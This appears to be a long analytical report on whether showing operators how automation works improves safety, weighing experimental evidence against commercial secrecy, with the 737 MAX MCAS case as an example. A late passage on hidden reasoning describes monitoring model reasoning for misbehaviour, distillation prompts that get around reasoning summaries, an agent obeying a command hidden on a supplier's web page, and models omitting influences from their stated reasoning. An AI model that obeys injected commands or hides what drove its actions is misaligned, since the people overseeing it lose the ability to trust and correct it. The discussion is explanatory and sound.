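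Even if controllers were much more likely to accept advice that matches their own methods, that wouldn't show that matching makes air traffic safer. A system that copies a controller's methods can suggest the same mistake the controller was about to make, and a controller who agrees faster has less time to notice it. Matching probably helps most when several solutions are equally safe and the controller simply prefers one. If the software has detected an aircraft that the controller overlooked, the right advice may well be unfamiliar, and the controller will need to see the reason for it.

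## Whether showing more helps operators

Operator transparency should help people accept more of a machine's correct decisions and catch more of its errors. Measuring only overall accuracy can hide whether it does both. If a machine is usually right, a display that leads people to agree with the machine more often will raise their accuracy even if they never catch a mistake. The time and effort needed to read a display also matter, because operators usually read it while doing something else.

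### Nuclear crews in a simulator

The most realistic experiments took place in a simulator of a complete nuclear power plant. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) reports three of them, all with licensed operating crews. In two, the automation worked on individual plant components. It included controllers, automatic programs and interlocks, which block an action until certain conditions hold. In the other, the automation carried out the whole procedure for starting the plant from cold, while the crew monitored it and intervened when necessary.

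Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, describe the information given to the crews. For the component automation, the more transparent displays showed the automation's activity next to the equipment it was acting on, and separate displays gave more detail on controllers and programs. One of the experiments added spoken messages. For the start-up automation, dedicated displays showed the current step, upcoming actions, any alerts and what the automation had already done. Without those displays, the crew could rely only on the plant's own readings.

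| Effect of more transparency | Component automation | Start-up automation |
|---|---|---|
| Responses to plant upsets | Faster | No clear benefit |
| Detecting deviations in the process | Better | Worse |
| Reaching the task's goals | Better | No difference |
| Workload | Lower | No difference |
| Situation awareness | Better in one experiment of two | No difference |

The start-up displays mostly showed the automation's activity and plans, so these results don't clearly contrast showing what automation is doing with exposing its inner logic. The spoken messages came closest to testing whether giving reasons helps. Operators rated their situation awareness higher when the messages told them which equipment had failed and why, but not when the messages only described behaviour. However, self-ratings may partly measure confidence. In a different experiment in the review, transparency improved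 people's results on a direct test of what they knew but didn't improve their self-ratings.

Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that the start-up crews couldn't watch both the plant and the automation, and that the separate displays drew their attention away from the plant. This is plausible, but the crews' job, the automation and the position of the information all changed between the experiments, so nobody can tell whether moving the same information onto the ordinary plant displays would have solved the problem. Skraaning and Jamieson conclude only that designers shouldn't assume the benefits extend to automation that takes over procedures, though an operator who has handed over a whole procedure has more to find out when it goes wrong.

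### More good advice accepted, no more bad advice rejected

Much of the other research is about software that recommends a decision. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024), 131 undergraduates chose which of two uninhabited vehicles to send on a mission. Software recommended one and was right 75% of the time. The students had 25 seconds to accept the recommendation or choose the other vehicle, and learned after each mission whether they and the software had been right.

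Each student completed 100 missions with a basic display and 100 with a more transparent one. The basic display showed how much weight the software gave travel time, fuel consumption and the risk of discovery. The transparent one also showed which vehicle the software rated better on each of these, and how it had adjusted the scores for conditions such as rain.

With the fuller display, students accepted correct advice more often, by 0.57 to 0.70 standard deviations. They also made correct decisions faster and reported less workload, but they were no better at rejecting wrong advice.

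This is surprising, because the fuller display exposed the software's errors. If the software had overlooked rain on a vehicle's route, the rain appeared on the map but not on the graph of the software's calculation. Students could notice the omission by comparing the two, but they then had to work out whether it mattered, because in a tenth of the missions with correct advice the software had also made a mistake that didn't change the answer. Twenty-five seconds may have been too short for this, or students may not have looked closely.

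In terms of the override formula, the fuller display reduced wrong overrides but didn't change the share of errors caught. This is an improvement, but the reason to keep an operator is to catch the machine's errors. A deployer could eliminate wrong overrides altogether by letting the machine act alone.

The students also became more biased towards agreeing with the software, which sounds as if the explanations had made them less critical. Part of this follows from how researchers calculate bias. The study used two standard measures:

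sensitivity = z(H) − z(W)

bias = −½ × [z(H) + z(W)]

H is the share of correct advice that people accept, W is the share of wrong advice they accept, and z converts each share into a position on the normal curve. Higher sensitivity means people are better at telling correct advice from wrong advice, and a lower bias score means they are more inclined to agree. Suppose W stays at 40% while H rises from 80% to 88%. Sensitivity rises from 1.09 to 1.43, and the bias score falls from −0.29 to −0.46. People then count as more biased towards agreement, even though they accept no more wrong advice than before.

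A better sign of over-reliance is a fall in the share of wrong advice that people reject. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* cites a 2021 experiment by Bhaskara and colleagues in which more transparency led people to reject a smaller share of wrong advice and made them worse overall at telling good advice from bad. But in one military planning experiment that van de Merwe and colleagues reviewed, people with more transparent displays accepted more correct proposals and rejected more incorrect ones.

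### What a confidence label adds

For 67 of the 131 students, each recommendation came with a label. "Highly confident" meant a 90% chance of being right, and "somewhat confident" meant 60%. The students used these labels. When the label was "somewhat confident", they rejected more of the wrong advice but also accepted less of the correct advice, took longer and reported more workload. Overall, they did no better than the 64 students who never saw a label.

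Rejecting every "somewhat confident" recommendation would have lowered a student's accuracy, because even those recommendations were right 60% of the time. The two labels were equally common, so a student who accepted every recommendation would have been right 75% of the time. One who rejected the "somewhat confident" ones would have been right on 90% of one half and 40% of the other, or 65% overall. The label could still have helped by prompting students to check the less confident recommendations more carefully, but it didn't make the fuller display any more useful.

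Confidence information helped pilots make decisions about ice forming on the aircraft in a 2006 experiment by McGuirl and Sarter. The system advising them was right 89% of the time when its confidence was high and only 25% when it was low. Pilots commonly reported rejecting all low-confidence advice, which was a good strategy even though some of that advice was correct.

When there are two options and accepting wrong advice is as harmful as rejecting correct advice, a label alone can justify rejecting advice only if the advice it marks is wrong more often than right. If accepting wrong advice is more harmful, operators should also reject advice at higher levels of confidence. At 60% confidence, for example, rejecting is worthwhile if accepting wrong advice is more than 1.5 times as harmful as rejecting correct advice. Operators therefore need to know what to do at each level of confidence,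 which they can't work out from a percentage alone.

Two studies of simulated collision avoidance at sea also found no benefit from confidence information. In *When Transparency Fails*, people who followed a highly reliable decision aid passed other ships at a safer distance, but adding a confidence rating changed neither how often people followed the advice nor how safe their manoeuvres were. Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025) got the same result in *Transparent systems, opaque results* when they displayed confidence estimates beside the recommendations.

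Pharmer and colleagues had more success giving instructions before the task. When they told participants which features of the situation the aid used, participants followed its advice more often and performed better. This is encouraging for Miller's idea of moving explanations to quieter times, because instructions given beforehand add nothing to the display. But following the aid's advice more often helps only if that advice is usually right.

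Graded alarms, such as "potentially too high" as well as "too high", have done better than simple on–off alarms in some experiments, where people had another task to do at the same time. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* suggests that busy people may rely more on such cues because they have less time to check the advice. The students in that study had only one task and could check it.

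### Showing a robot's guess

Transparency has a clearer benefit when the machine has to infer what the operator wants. In *What Is My Robot Thinking?* (Belsare, Karimi and colleagues, 2026), 25 people recruited on a university campus used joysticks to move objects with a robot arm, while software predicted which object they wanted and blended its movements with theirs. The software's share of control increased with its confidence, so a wrong prediction could pull the arm towards the wrong object.

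The researchers kept the software the same and varied only the feedback. Some runs had no feedback. In others, a tablet showed either a box around the object the software had guessed or boxes around every candidate with a confidence score for each. Both kinds of feedback also had spoken versions.

All four kinds of feedback increased the share of time the guess matched the intended object. They also reduced the number of times the guess changed, which the researchers used as a measure of how much people were correcting the robot. Adding the other candidates and their scores did not consistently improve the results further.

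Preferences depended on the task. The detailed visual display was the favorite of 52% of people when putting groceries on shelves, but of only 16% when sorting recycling from a more cluttered table, where 48% preferred the single box. The single box was the only feedback that reliably increased trust, and it did so only in the sorting task, from 4.56 to 5.52 on a seven-point scale. Hardly anyone preferred the detailed spoken version, which one participant found too distracting.

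The single box probably worked so well because people already knew which object they wanted. They could see immediately whether the guess was right and correct it with the joystick they were holding. The students choosing vehicles had to redo part of a calculation to find an error. So whether operators can check a display quickly and independently may matter more than how much it reveals.

Belsare and colleagues report agreement between person and robot but not whether people finished sooner or dropped fewer objects. They also note that tests need to include people with motor impairments, who are among the intended users of such robots.

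### Ship's officers, pilots and air traffic

A ship's officer usually can't check a proposed course change at a glance. *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, a doctoral dissertation, developed displays for checking these proposals that showed the collision-avoidance system's reasoning in layers. The displays were based on observations and interviews with 11 navigators and design workshops with five.

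Van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues (2024) then tested the approach in *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness*, using 34 navigators, 16 traffic situations and four levels of transparency. More transparent displays improved situation awareness without increasing workload, but navigators took longer to understand a situation when the display included the system's reasoning. A short delay may be acceptable on a ship but could be too long in a car. The navigators' task was to interpret the system's information, so the experiment is better evidence about their understanding than about whether they would have taken over at the right moment.

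Jose, Madsen and colleagues (2026), in *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?*, tried a shorter kind of explanation, called a contrastive explanation, with four experienced marine officers. It gives the reason the system chose one manoeuvre over another. The planner adds up penalties for each possible manoeuvre, including for collision risk, breaking the navigation rules and changing course or speed, and proposes the one with the lowest total. The explanation gives only the objective on which the proposed manoeuvre most improves on the alternative.

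Suppose the planner compares a turn with slowing down and calculates these penalties:

| Objective | Turn | Slow down | Advantage of turning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision risk | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| Keeping to the planned course | 4 | 0 | −4 |
| Keeping to the planned speed | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 6 | 9 | 3 |

The explanation would be that the turn leaves more distance from the other ship. It would leave out that slowing down keeps the ship on course, because the method uses only objectives on which the proposal is better. The officers could still get this information from a separate table showing the course and speed of each option.

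This could persuade an officer to accept a bad manoeuvre. If the planner has missed a fishing boat in the path of the turn, its collision penalty for turning will be too low, and the explanation may give safety as the reason to turn. Jose and colleagues couldn't test this because their simulated planner had the exact positions of the other vessels.

The officers' responses suggested that the explanations helped them understand the planner's objectives. The officers found them most valuable in complex encounters with several vessels, although the explanations could also increase workload. Jose and colleagues suggest showing them on demand or only in certain situations. Their study had four participants, so it offers useful design feedback but little evidence about safety. In Tatasciore and colleagues' study, participants did no better when they could choose how much detail to see, which gives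 some reason to doubt that showing explanations on demand is enough.

Evidence from aviation in the 2022 review is thinner. In one experiment, people playing the role of air traffic controllers accepted or rejected software's advice on keeping aircraft apart. More transparency led to fewer conflicts between aircraft, but this isn't one of the four studies the review identifies as using experts. In another, airline pilots acted as ground operators and checked software's proposals for diverting flights. They did less checking when there was more transparency. They may have understood the proposals sooner or trusted them too much, and the number of checks doesn't show which.

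### What the reviews can settle

Van de Merwe and colleagues found 17 experiments on transparency in safety-critical work, published up to January 2021. The results depended partly on what people had to do.

| Operator's job | Experiments | Performance with more transparency | Workload |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge the machine's proposals | 6 | Usually more correct decisions, mixed effects on speed | No change |
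| Supervise and intervene | 5 | Usually better, but worse in the nuclear start-up | Usually lower |
| Watch only | 6 | Hardly measured | Mixed |

The overall trend favours transparency, but twelve of the studies used students or other people without relevant expertise. Sample sizes ranged from 10 to 176, and the studies reported their statistics too differently for the reviewers to combine them.

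According to *Transparent systems, opaque results*, a 2023 meta-analysis by Sargent and colleagues found that transparency had a large benefit for accuracy and a medium benefit for speed, across both normal operation and automation failures. Transparency also improved situation awareness and made people more dependent on the automation. The increase in both accuracy and dependence is consistent with the vehicle experiment, where students gained by accepting more correct advice. Average accuracy can't show whether people also caught more errors.

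Averages are also hard to interpret because the same label can cover different displays. In *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency*, Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe (2020) examined tests of the SAT model and found that researchers had put similar information at different levels, sometimes within the same display. Some results for performance and trust matched the model's predictions, but those for situation awareness were sparse and weak. Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe concluded that it was too early to call the model validated, and wanted experiments to include a comparison with no transparency.

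### Reading time and rare errors

More information can fail to help operators because they have to read it. In a 2020 experiment by Guznov and colleagues, people supervised a robot on a track and put it back when it strayed. Some of the robot's messages included only what it had detected and what it was doing, while others also included the purpose, such as avoiding a collision. According to van de Merwe and colleagues, the more transparent messages did not improve awareness or performance but did increase workload, which the experimenters attributed to the extra reading.

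Good design can reduce this added workload. Most of the experiments in the review found no increase in workload, and the nuclear displays for component automation reduced it. Putting information beside the equipment it concerns probably saves operators from searching for it or working it out, whereas a separate screen gives them another thing to watch.

A harder problem is that people have little reason to read explanations from a machine that is nearly always right. Suppose checking an explanation takes 10 seconds and always reveals any error. If the machine is wrong a quarter of the time, as in the vehicle experiment, an operator finds one error for every 40 seconds of checking. If it is wrong once in 1,000 decisions, finding an error takes almost three hours of checking. An operator with other work to do will sensibly check less often.

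In a 2023 experiment, Gegoff and colleagues told people how reliable the software was before each block of missions. More transparency helped people reject wrong advice when reliability was lower. But they still accepted more wrong advice when reliability was high, even with more transparency, perhaps because they no longer examined the display closely enough. Experiments with frequent errors therefore probably overestimate how much transparency helps people catch mistakes in very reliable systems.

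### The experiment that is missing

The strongest evidence for transparency comes from showing licensed nuclear operators what local automation is doing to particular equipment. Good but narrower evidence supports showing people who share control of a robot its estimate of what they want. When people judge a machine's proposals, showing them the reasons for those proposals usually improves their decisions, although much of that evidence comes from students and the gain may consist mainly of accepting more good advice. There is little evidence that confidence scores help unless they identify advice that operators should reject.

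None of these experiments tests whether transparency helps experienced operators catch the rare errors of a highly reliable system that does a whole job. A suitable experiment would compare a basic display, one that shows the system's activity, and one that also gives its reasons. Some operators would see the extra information on their normal screens and others on a separate screen, which would help explain the nuclear start-up result. Some of the planted errors should also distort the explanation, as a missed fishing boat would, so that operators have to notice that a convincing reason is wrong.

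The main obstacle is the number of operators needed. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 65% in the share of errors caught, researchers would need about 170 planted errors for each display. If each operator encountered only one, so that none came to expect it, comparing two displays would take about 340 operators. Giving each operator five errors over a year would reduce that to about 68, but only if encountering one error didn't make people more alert to the next. Airlines and nuclear plants already bring operators back to simulators for regular training, so several could run the same test and pool their results over a few years.

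## The case for commercial secrecy

Anyone who wants to plant realistic errors in a simulator has to know how the real system tends to fail. The developer usually knows this best but may refuse to say. It has a reasonable case for refusing, because it spent years and a lot of money finding out what works, and a court can't undo the disclosure once a competitor has read it.

### What counts as a trade secret

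Article 39 of TRIPS, the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property, sets the international minimum. The text reproduced in the Japan Patent Office's *TRIPS Agreement* requires three things of information: the commercial value and reasonable steps already mentioned, and secrecy, meaning that people who normally deal with that kind of information don't generally know it or have ready access to it.

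*Directive (EU) 2016/943 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016) repeats these tests almost word for word. The United States Code's *§1839. Definitions* (2021) gives a similar definition and mentions programs and codes by name. The secrecy test applies to the information as a whole, so a set of training photographs can qualify even if every photograph is public, as long as outsiders don't know which ones the company chose and how it labelled them.

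Trade secret law forbids dishonest ways of getting a company's information, such as theft, bribery or breach of confidence, but it doesn't give the company a monopoly on that information. Under both EU and US law, a rival may work out the same method independently or buy the product and take it apart, although the EU directive allows contracts to forbid taking the product apart.

### Why patents and copyright don't do the job

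To get a patent, a company must describe its invention clearly enough for a skilled person to carry it out, which means publishing what it wants to hide. A patent can also take years to become enforceable, which is a long time in a field where the technology changes every few months.

Copyright in a program covers the code as written but not the method or the mathematics, so a rival can write its own program that uses the same method. Copyright in a data set covers at most the selection or arrangement, so it doesn't protect the individual measurements, which are costly to collect. It is unclear how well copyright protects a trained model's weights, the numbers it learns from the data.

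| | Patent | Copyright | Trade secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covers | New inventions | Code as written; selection or arrangement of data | Any valuable information its holder keeps secret |
| Must the holder publish? | Yes | No | No, and publication ends the protection |
| Stops independent discovery? | Yes | No | No |
| Minimum term | 20 years from filing | Usually at least 50 years | None; lasts while the secret does |

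Owners of a trade secret lose their property right in it if they disclose it to people who have no duty to keep it confidential, as the US Supreme Court explained in *Ruckelshaus v Monsanto*, a 1984 case about pesticide data. A company can always publish withheld information later but can't undo publication, so it has good reason to be cautious about publishing. This is a much weaker reason to refuse to share a secret with an airline or hospital that has signed a confidentiality agreement, because disclosure on those terms doesn't end the protection.

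### Telling an agency but not the public

In the US, a company can give information to a federal agency and still keep it from the public. The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request an agency's records, but its Exemption 4 lets agencies withhold trade secrets and confidential commercial or financial information. Companies usually label this material "confidential business information".

NHTSA, the US road-safety agency, has its own procedure for confidentiality claims, set out in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Confidential Business Information* (2003). A company official signs a certificate that the material is confidential, and the agency decides whether to accept the claim. General or nonspecific claims may fail, according to the Code of Federal Regulations' *What if I am submitting multiple items of information?* (2014). Even when NHTSA accepts a claim, the Code of Federal Regulations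 (2014) allows it to share the material with other federal agencies, and with contractors who agree not to release it.

For decades, courts commonly asked whether releasing such information would cause the company "substantial competitive harm". The Supreme Court ended that test in 2019, in a case that began when a South Dakota newspaper, the Argus Leader, asked how much individual grocery shops received in food-stamp payments. According to the Department of Justice's summary, *Food Mktg. Inst. v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and the government has given an assurance of privacy. The court did not decide whether the assurance is necessary.

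Suppose a developer gives NHTSA a list of sensor faults, and a journalist requests it. Under the old test, withholding the list required showing that rivals would gain substantially from it. Under the new test, it may be enough that the developer never publishes such lists and the agency promised to keep this one private. Justice Breyer, who dissented in part with two colleagues, objected that this lets business and government withhold information from the public whenever both prefer to. He would have required genuine harm to the owner's economic or business interests.

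A different law has since brought back part of the harm test. Since 2016, agencies may withhold information under an exemption only if they reasonably foresee harm to an interest the exemption protects, or if another law forbids disclosure. In *Seife v. FDA* (2022), the federal appeals court for the Second Circuit held that Exemption 4 protects only the company's commercial or financial interests. According to Crowell & Moring's *Second Circuit Holds FOIA Exemption 4 Still Requires Showing of Competitive Harm*, the court rejected the government's argument that losing confidentiality was enough harm. The ruling binds only courts in that circuit, which covers New York, Connecticut and Vermont.

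None of this prevents a legislature from requiring disclosure. *Into Uncharted Waters* (Kilic, 2024) recounts how the US tried and failed to have TRIPS recognise trade secrets as property. American law treats them as property, so the government may owe compensation if it publishes them. But in the Monsanto case, the US Supreme Court limited that claim to data submitted between 1972 and 1978, when the law guaranteed confidentiality. After 1978, companies submitted safety data knowing that the agency could publish it, and a company that disliked those terms could sell its pesticide elsewhere. The EU directive also leaves in place any law that requires companies to disclose secrets in the public interest. Developers who oppose a new disclosure rule therefore need to show that it would do more harm than good, and they have five main arguments.

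### Paying for data and testing

The first argument is that secrecy protects investment. Suppose a developer spends $100 million on driving data and tests, and a system built on them would earn $150 million if only one company sold it. If a rival gets the data free and takes half the market, each company earns $75 million. The developer loses $25 million, and wouldn't have collected the data if it had foreseen this. The EU directive similarly justifies protecting secrets on the grounds that businesses invest less when others can take the returns.

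This is a strong argument for protecting raw driving records, labelled images, detailed maps and simulation software. It hardly applies to a summary of test results or a list of conditions the system can't handle, because a rival can't train anything on those.

A company can also secure a return without secrecy. Under the 1978 pesticide law, a competitor needed Monsanto's permission for the first ten years to use its data in an application, and had to offer compensation for using it until the fifteenth year. The public could still read most of the safety data, though not the manufacturing processes. This works for pesticides because a competitor needs the agency's approval to sell, so the agency can reject one that breaks these rules. The same approach would protect driving software less in places where a company can sell it without prior approval.

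### Copying by rivals

Rivals can also copy a design without the data. In 2017, Waymo accused Uber of obtaining secrets about Waymo's laser sensors through a former employee. They settled for about $245 million, and Uber agreed not to use the disputed information, according to The IP Strategist's *Finding the Balance Between Protecting Trade Secrets and Public Safety Disclosures*. The article, from February 2026, lists things an automated vehicle company might protect, including source code, network designs, trained weights and calibration techniques. The case for protecting weights is especially clear because a rival that obtains them may be able to run the model without training its own.

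This argument is weaker when developers use it to withhold known faults. A list of faults can have some competitive value, because a rival might learn from it which approaches to avoid. But the developer would probably lose more from customers buying something else. The Supreme Court distinguished these two losses in a footnote to the Monsanto decision. If publication reveals a product's harmful side effects and sales fall, the company hasn't lost a trade secret, because sales fell as a result of the product becoming less valuable to buyers.

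That footnote concerned compensation, not the definition of a trade secret, and the EU directive is more generous to companies. The directive's preamble treats information as commercially valuable if disclosing it unlawfully is likely to harm the holder's business or financial interests. A list of faults could qualify. Kilic complains that companies can now easily claim secrecy for AI systems and that these claims are hard for others to challenge, and vague definitions like this one help explain why.

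### Attackers

Security gives developers a reason to keep secrets even from people who will never compete with them. Someone with a model's weights can search on their own computer for inputs that fool it, and nobody will notice the attempts. Someone with the source code can look for flaws in the same way.

Security engineers often argue against secrecy by citing a principle from nineteenth-century cryptography that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key, because secrets leak and a key is easy to replace. The principle is less reassuring for a learned model, which has no equivalent of a key. If an attacker finds a pattern of stickers that makes a car misread a stop sign, the developer may have to retrain the model and update every car.

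There is a good case for withholding weights, access codes and the details of flaws that the developer hasn't yet fixed. Once the developer has fixed a flaw, there is much less reason to hide it. The case for withholding a system's general limits is weaker, because the people who work with the system need to know them. An officer on a ship's bridge needs to know every night that the radar often misses small wooden boats, even though that information might also help a smuggler.

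### Gaming by the people being judged

If a hospital's triage program gives priority to anyone who reports chest pain, patients may learn to report it even when they don't have it. Publishing the rule would then make it less accurate. The danger depends on how easily someone can change the input without changing the condition it is supposed to indicate, so it is greater for reported symptoms than for blood test results.

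The argument therefore justifies keeping secret the exact weight that a program gives to easily faked information. It doesn't justify hiding how often the program is wrong, or keeping the rule from the nurse who has to decide whether to override it. It also has little relevance to most cockpits and control rooms, because disclosing how the software works doesn't change hazards such as bad weather.

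Developers can also game tests. Volkswagen's diesel cars contained software that recognised official emissions tests and ran the pollution controls fully only during them. This cheating was easy because the test procedure was public and the code was secret. The case suggests that regulators should keep some test scenarios secret, but it doesn't support letting developers hide their code from regulators.

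### Performance instead of source code

The most practical argument is that operators and regulators need to know how a system performs, and can learn this without its source code. *Finding the Balance* suggests that regulators test automated vehicles themselves, including how the vehicles respond to emergencies and malfunctions, so that companies don't have to publish their designs. The argument is mostly right for operators, since the ship's officer could judge a course change without seeing the code. Volkswagen's cheating also partly supports it, since university researchers found the excess pollution by measuring cars on the road.

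Tests are less useful for very rare failures. A tester who observes no errors needs about 3 ÷ p decisions to conclude with 95% confidence that a system's error rate is below p. That is 3,000 decisions for a rate of one in 1,000 and 3 million for one in a million. The decisions must all be made in realistic conditions, and a software update may require the tester to start again. A regulator that wants assurance about very rare failures will usually have to examine the design as well, though it can do so confidentially.

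A developer that withholds its code on the grounds that test results are enough can't reasonably withhold the test results too. Yet *Finding the Balance* also proposes that companies leave confidential information out of their permit applications. That would prevent public records requests from exposing the information, but the regulator would know less too. Robotaxi companies have already fought to keep parts of their applications from the public.

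### When the answers give the secret away

Keeping a learned model's code and weights secret doesn't fully protect it, because its outputs carry information about how it works. A rival can send it many questions and train another model on the answers, a technique called distillation. Answers that include the steps leading to them are more useful for this.

In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, a language model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. OpenAI chose to show users only a summary of that reasoning, and its announcement, *Learning to Reason with LLMs*, gave "competitive advantage" as one of the reasons. Another reason was safety, because OpenAI hoped to monitor the raw reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. It thought this would work only if it didn't train the model to make its reasoning presentable, and it didn't want to show users the unpolished result.

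Other developers made similar choices. In 2025, Google replaced the raw reasoning of its Gemini models with summaries, and Anthropic began summarising the reasoning of its Claude 4 models, describing this in its documentation as a way to prevent misuse. However, the Chinese developer DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025 with the reasoning visible.

In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. *Detecting and Preventing Distillation Attacks* describes prompts that asked Claude to reconstruct the reasoning behind a finished answer, which is a way to get around a developer's practice of showing only a summary of that reasoning. Anthropic said it was developing safeguards that would make Claude's outputs less useful for distillation without making them worse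 for legitimate customers.

Developers have good reason to rely on hiding their systems' reasoning, because trade secret law may give them little protection. Studying a product's ordinary outputs as a customer is close to lawful reverse engineering, unless a contract forbids it. Using fraudulent accounts to obtain those outputs may be unlawful, because US law counts misrepresentation among the improper means of acquiring a secret.

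Customers have more trouble investigating a mistake when a company keeps its model's full reasoning secret. Suppose a hospital uses an AI agent, a program in which a language model uses other software to carry out a series of actions, and the agent orders the wrong catheters. The hospital's log contains its instructions, the web pages the agent opened and the order. The agent may have misread the catalogue, put a low price ahead of the hospital's instructions, or followed a command someone had hidden on a supplier's page. Each explanation calls for a different fix, and the full reasoning might indicate which is right. A summary could leave out the decisive step, and the hospital would be unable to check it against the full reasoning.

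OpenAI and Anthropic have both offered ways for customers to receive the full reasoning in encrypted form, which their software can pass back to the model for the next step. The hospital may therefore be storing a record of what went wrong that only the developer can read. When Google replaced the raw reasoning with summaries, VentureBeat reported complaints from software developers who had used it to find faults in their own products.

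The hospital can still rerun the task without the suspicious web page and see whether the order changes. It would have to do this many times because the model's behaviour varies between runs, and it may not be able to if the developer has withdrawn that version of the model. The full reasoning would give the hospital a useful lead but not proof, because a model's reasoning can leave out what influenced it. In Anthropic's 2025 study *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet used hints that the researchers had slipped into questions, it mentioned them in its reasoning only about a quarter of the time.

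The danger of distillation justifies refusing to give everyone raw reasoning in bulk, but it is a poor reason to refuse one hospital the reasoning behind one bad order, because a rival could learn almost nothing from so little text. In its 2025 documentation, Anthropic told customers who needed Claude 4's full reasoning to contact its sales team, so it evidently thought it could show the text to some of them.

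## The case against secrecy: what pilots, doctors and regulators were not told

Pilots are responsible for their flights, doctors for their treatments and regulators for what they approve. Critics of secrecy argue that they can't meet these responsibilities properly when they have no way to check the system involved. Abbink made a similar point about drivers who take the blame for automation they had little chance of correcting. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor, applied the idea to companies at a US Senate hearing in February 2026. According to CBS News' *Tesla and Waymo executives defend the safety of self-driving cars*, he said that the companies that develop and deploy automated vehicles are the drivers, and that a vehicle is only as safe as the company responsible for it. If so, someone outside the company has to be able to check it.

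Developers can inform airlines and regulators in confidence, so this argument doesn't require them to publish everything. They can reply that the pilot, doctor or regulator already knows enough to do the job, as Boeing did about its 737 MAX.

### MCAS

On 29 October 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed into the sea off Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed near Addis Ababa, killing all 157. On both flights, a false reading from one sensor led the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to push the nose down repeatedly.

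The MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward. When the nose is high relative to the oncoming air, the engine housings produce extra lift, and the nose rises more easily than on the older aircraft. Boeing added MCAS to offset this by tilting the stabiliser, the small horizontal wing at the tail. The original version worked in a cycle:

1. With the flaps up and the autopilot off, MCAS read the angle of the oncoming air from one of the aircraft's two sensors.
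2. If the angle was too high, it tilted the stabiliser to push the nose down, at 0.27 degrees per second for up to 2.5 degrees. A full movement took about nine seconds.
3. The pilots could stop the movement and reverse it with the trim switches on their control columns.
4. Five seconds after they released the switches, MCAS acted again if the sensor reading was still too high.

Each correction by the pilots allowed MCAS to push the nose down again. On earlier 737s, pulling back on the column stopped the stabiliser from moving nose-down automatically. Boeing disabled that cutout for MCAS because a pilot might well be pulling back when the system was needed.

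On the Lion Air flight, the left sensor read about 21 degrees too high. According to the 2019 final report by Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee, the crew countered MCAS more than 20 times. The captain then handed control to the first officer, whose corrections were shorter, and the aircraft dived. Throughout, a stall warning shook the captain's control column, and the two pilots' instruments showed different speeds and altitudes.

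The trim switches worked, so the pilots could change what the system did. But they didn't know that the system existed, why the nose kept dropping, or that it would drop again five seconds after each correction.

### Why Boeing left it out of the manual

In *The Design, Development and Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), the US House transportation committee traced how the pilots came to know so little about MCAS. Boeing first designed the system to act only in sharp manoeuvres at high speed and to move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. Boeing later extended it to lower speeds, where it could act without a sharp manoeuvre and move the stabiliser four times as far.

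In March 2016, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 asked the FAA to let the company leave MCAS out of the flight crew manual. The officials who decided on pilot training agreed, without knowing that MCAS could also operate at low speed. Boeing admitted in a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department that two of its technical pilots had deceived those officials. A jury acquitted the chief technical pilot of fraud the following year.

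Boeing left MCAS out of the manual to save money on certification and training. The committee found minutes of a 2013 meeting in which Boeing employees warned that presenting MCAS as a new function could lead to more of both. Boeing had also promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if pilots of the older 737 needed simulator training to fly the MAX. Trade secret law had little to do with the omission, because a paragraph telling pilots that the system existed, and would act again after five seconds, would have been of almost no use to Airbus. Weaker trade secret protection therefore wouldn't have put MCAS in the manual.

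### Boeing's defence

Boeing argued that pilots didn't need to know about MCAS because they already had a procedure for a runaway stabiliser, one that moves when it shouldn't. The crew flips two switches to cut power to the stabiliser's motor, then turns a wheel by hand to move the stabiliser. The procedure works whatever is causing the movement, and a manual that explained every possible cause would be very long.

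Some evidence supports this defence. The day before the crash, another Lion Air crew met the same fault on the same aircraft, cut the power and flew on to Jakarta. They had help from a third pilot who happened to be in the cockpit.

The defence relies on pilots recognising a runaway stabiliser quickly. MCAS stopped when the pilots trimmed and then started again, so it didn't look much like the continuous movement they had trained for. Boeing followed guidance that assumed pilots would respond within four seconds, by which time MCAS would have moved the stabiliser about 1.1 degrees. According to the House committee, one of Boeing's test pilots took more than ten seconds in a simulator, long enough for MCAS to move the stabiliser the full 2.5 degrees, and judged the result catastrophic. In 2019 the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) said that Boeing's assessment hadn't considered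 how the other alarms set off by a failed sensor would affect pilots.

The Ethiopian crash complicates the critics' case too. After the Lion Air crash, Boeing and the FAA had reminded airlines of the procedure for cutting power to the trim motor. The Ethiopian crew cut the power, but the aircraft was flying too fast for them to turn the trim wheel by hand. They restored the power, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. American investigators thought the Ethiopian report paid too little attention to how the crew contributed, including by leaving the engines at take-off thrust.

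Telling the Lion Air crew about MCAS would probably have helped them, but it wouldn't have made the design safe. Not telling FAA officials about the low-speed version may have done more harm, because they could have asked why it relied on one sensor. Before the MAX returned to service, Boeing changed MCAS to compare both sensors and to act only once each time the angle becomes too high. The FAA also required simulator training, the expense Boeing had tried to avoid.

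### Epic's sepsis alert

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and doctors try to treat it early with antibiotics. Epic, whose software holds the patient records of many American hospitals, supplied them with a model that regularly calculated a score for each patient's risk of sepsis. Hospitals could set the model to alert staff when the score passed a threshold.

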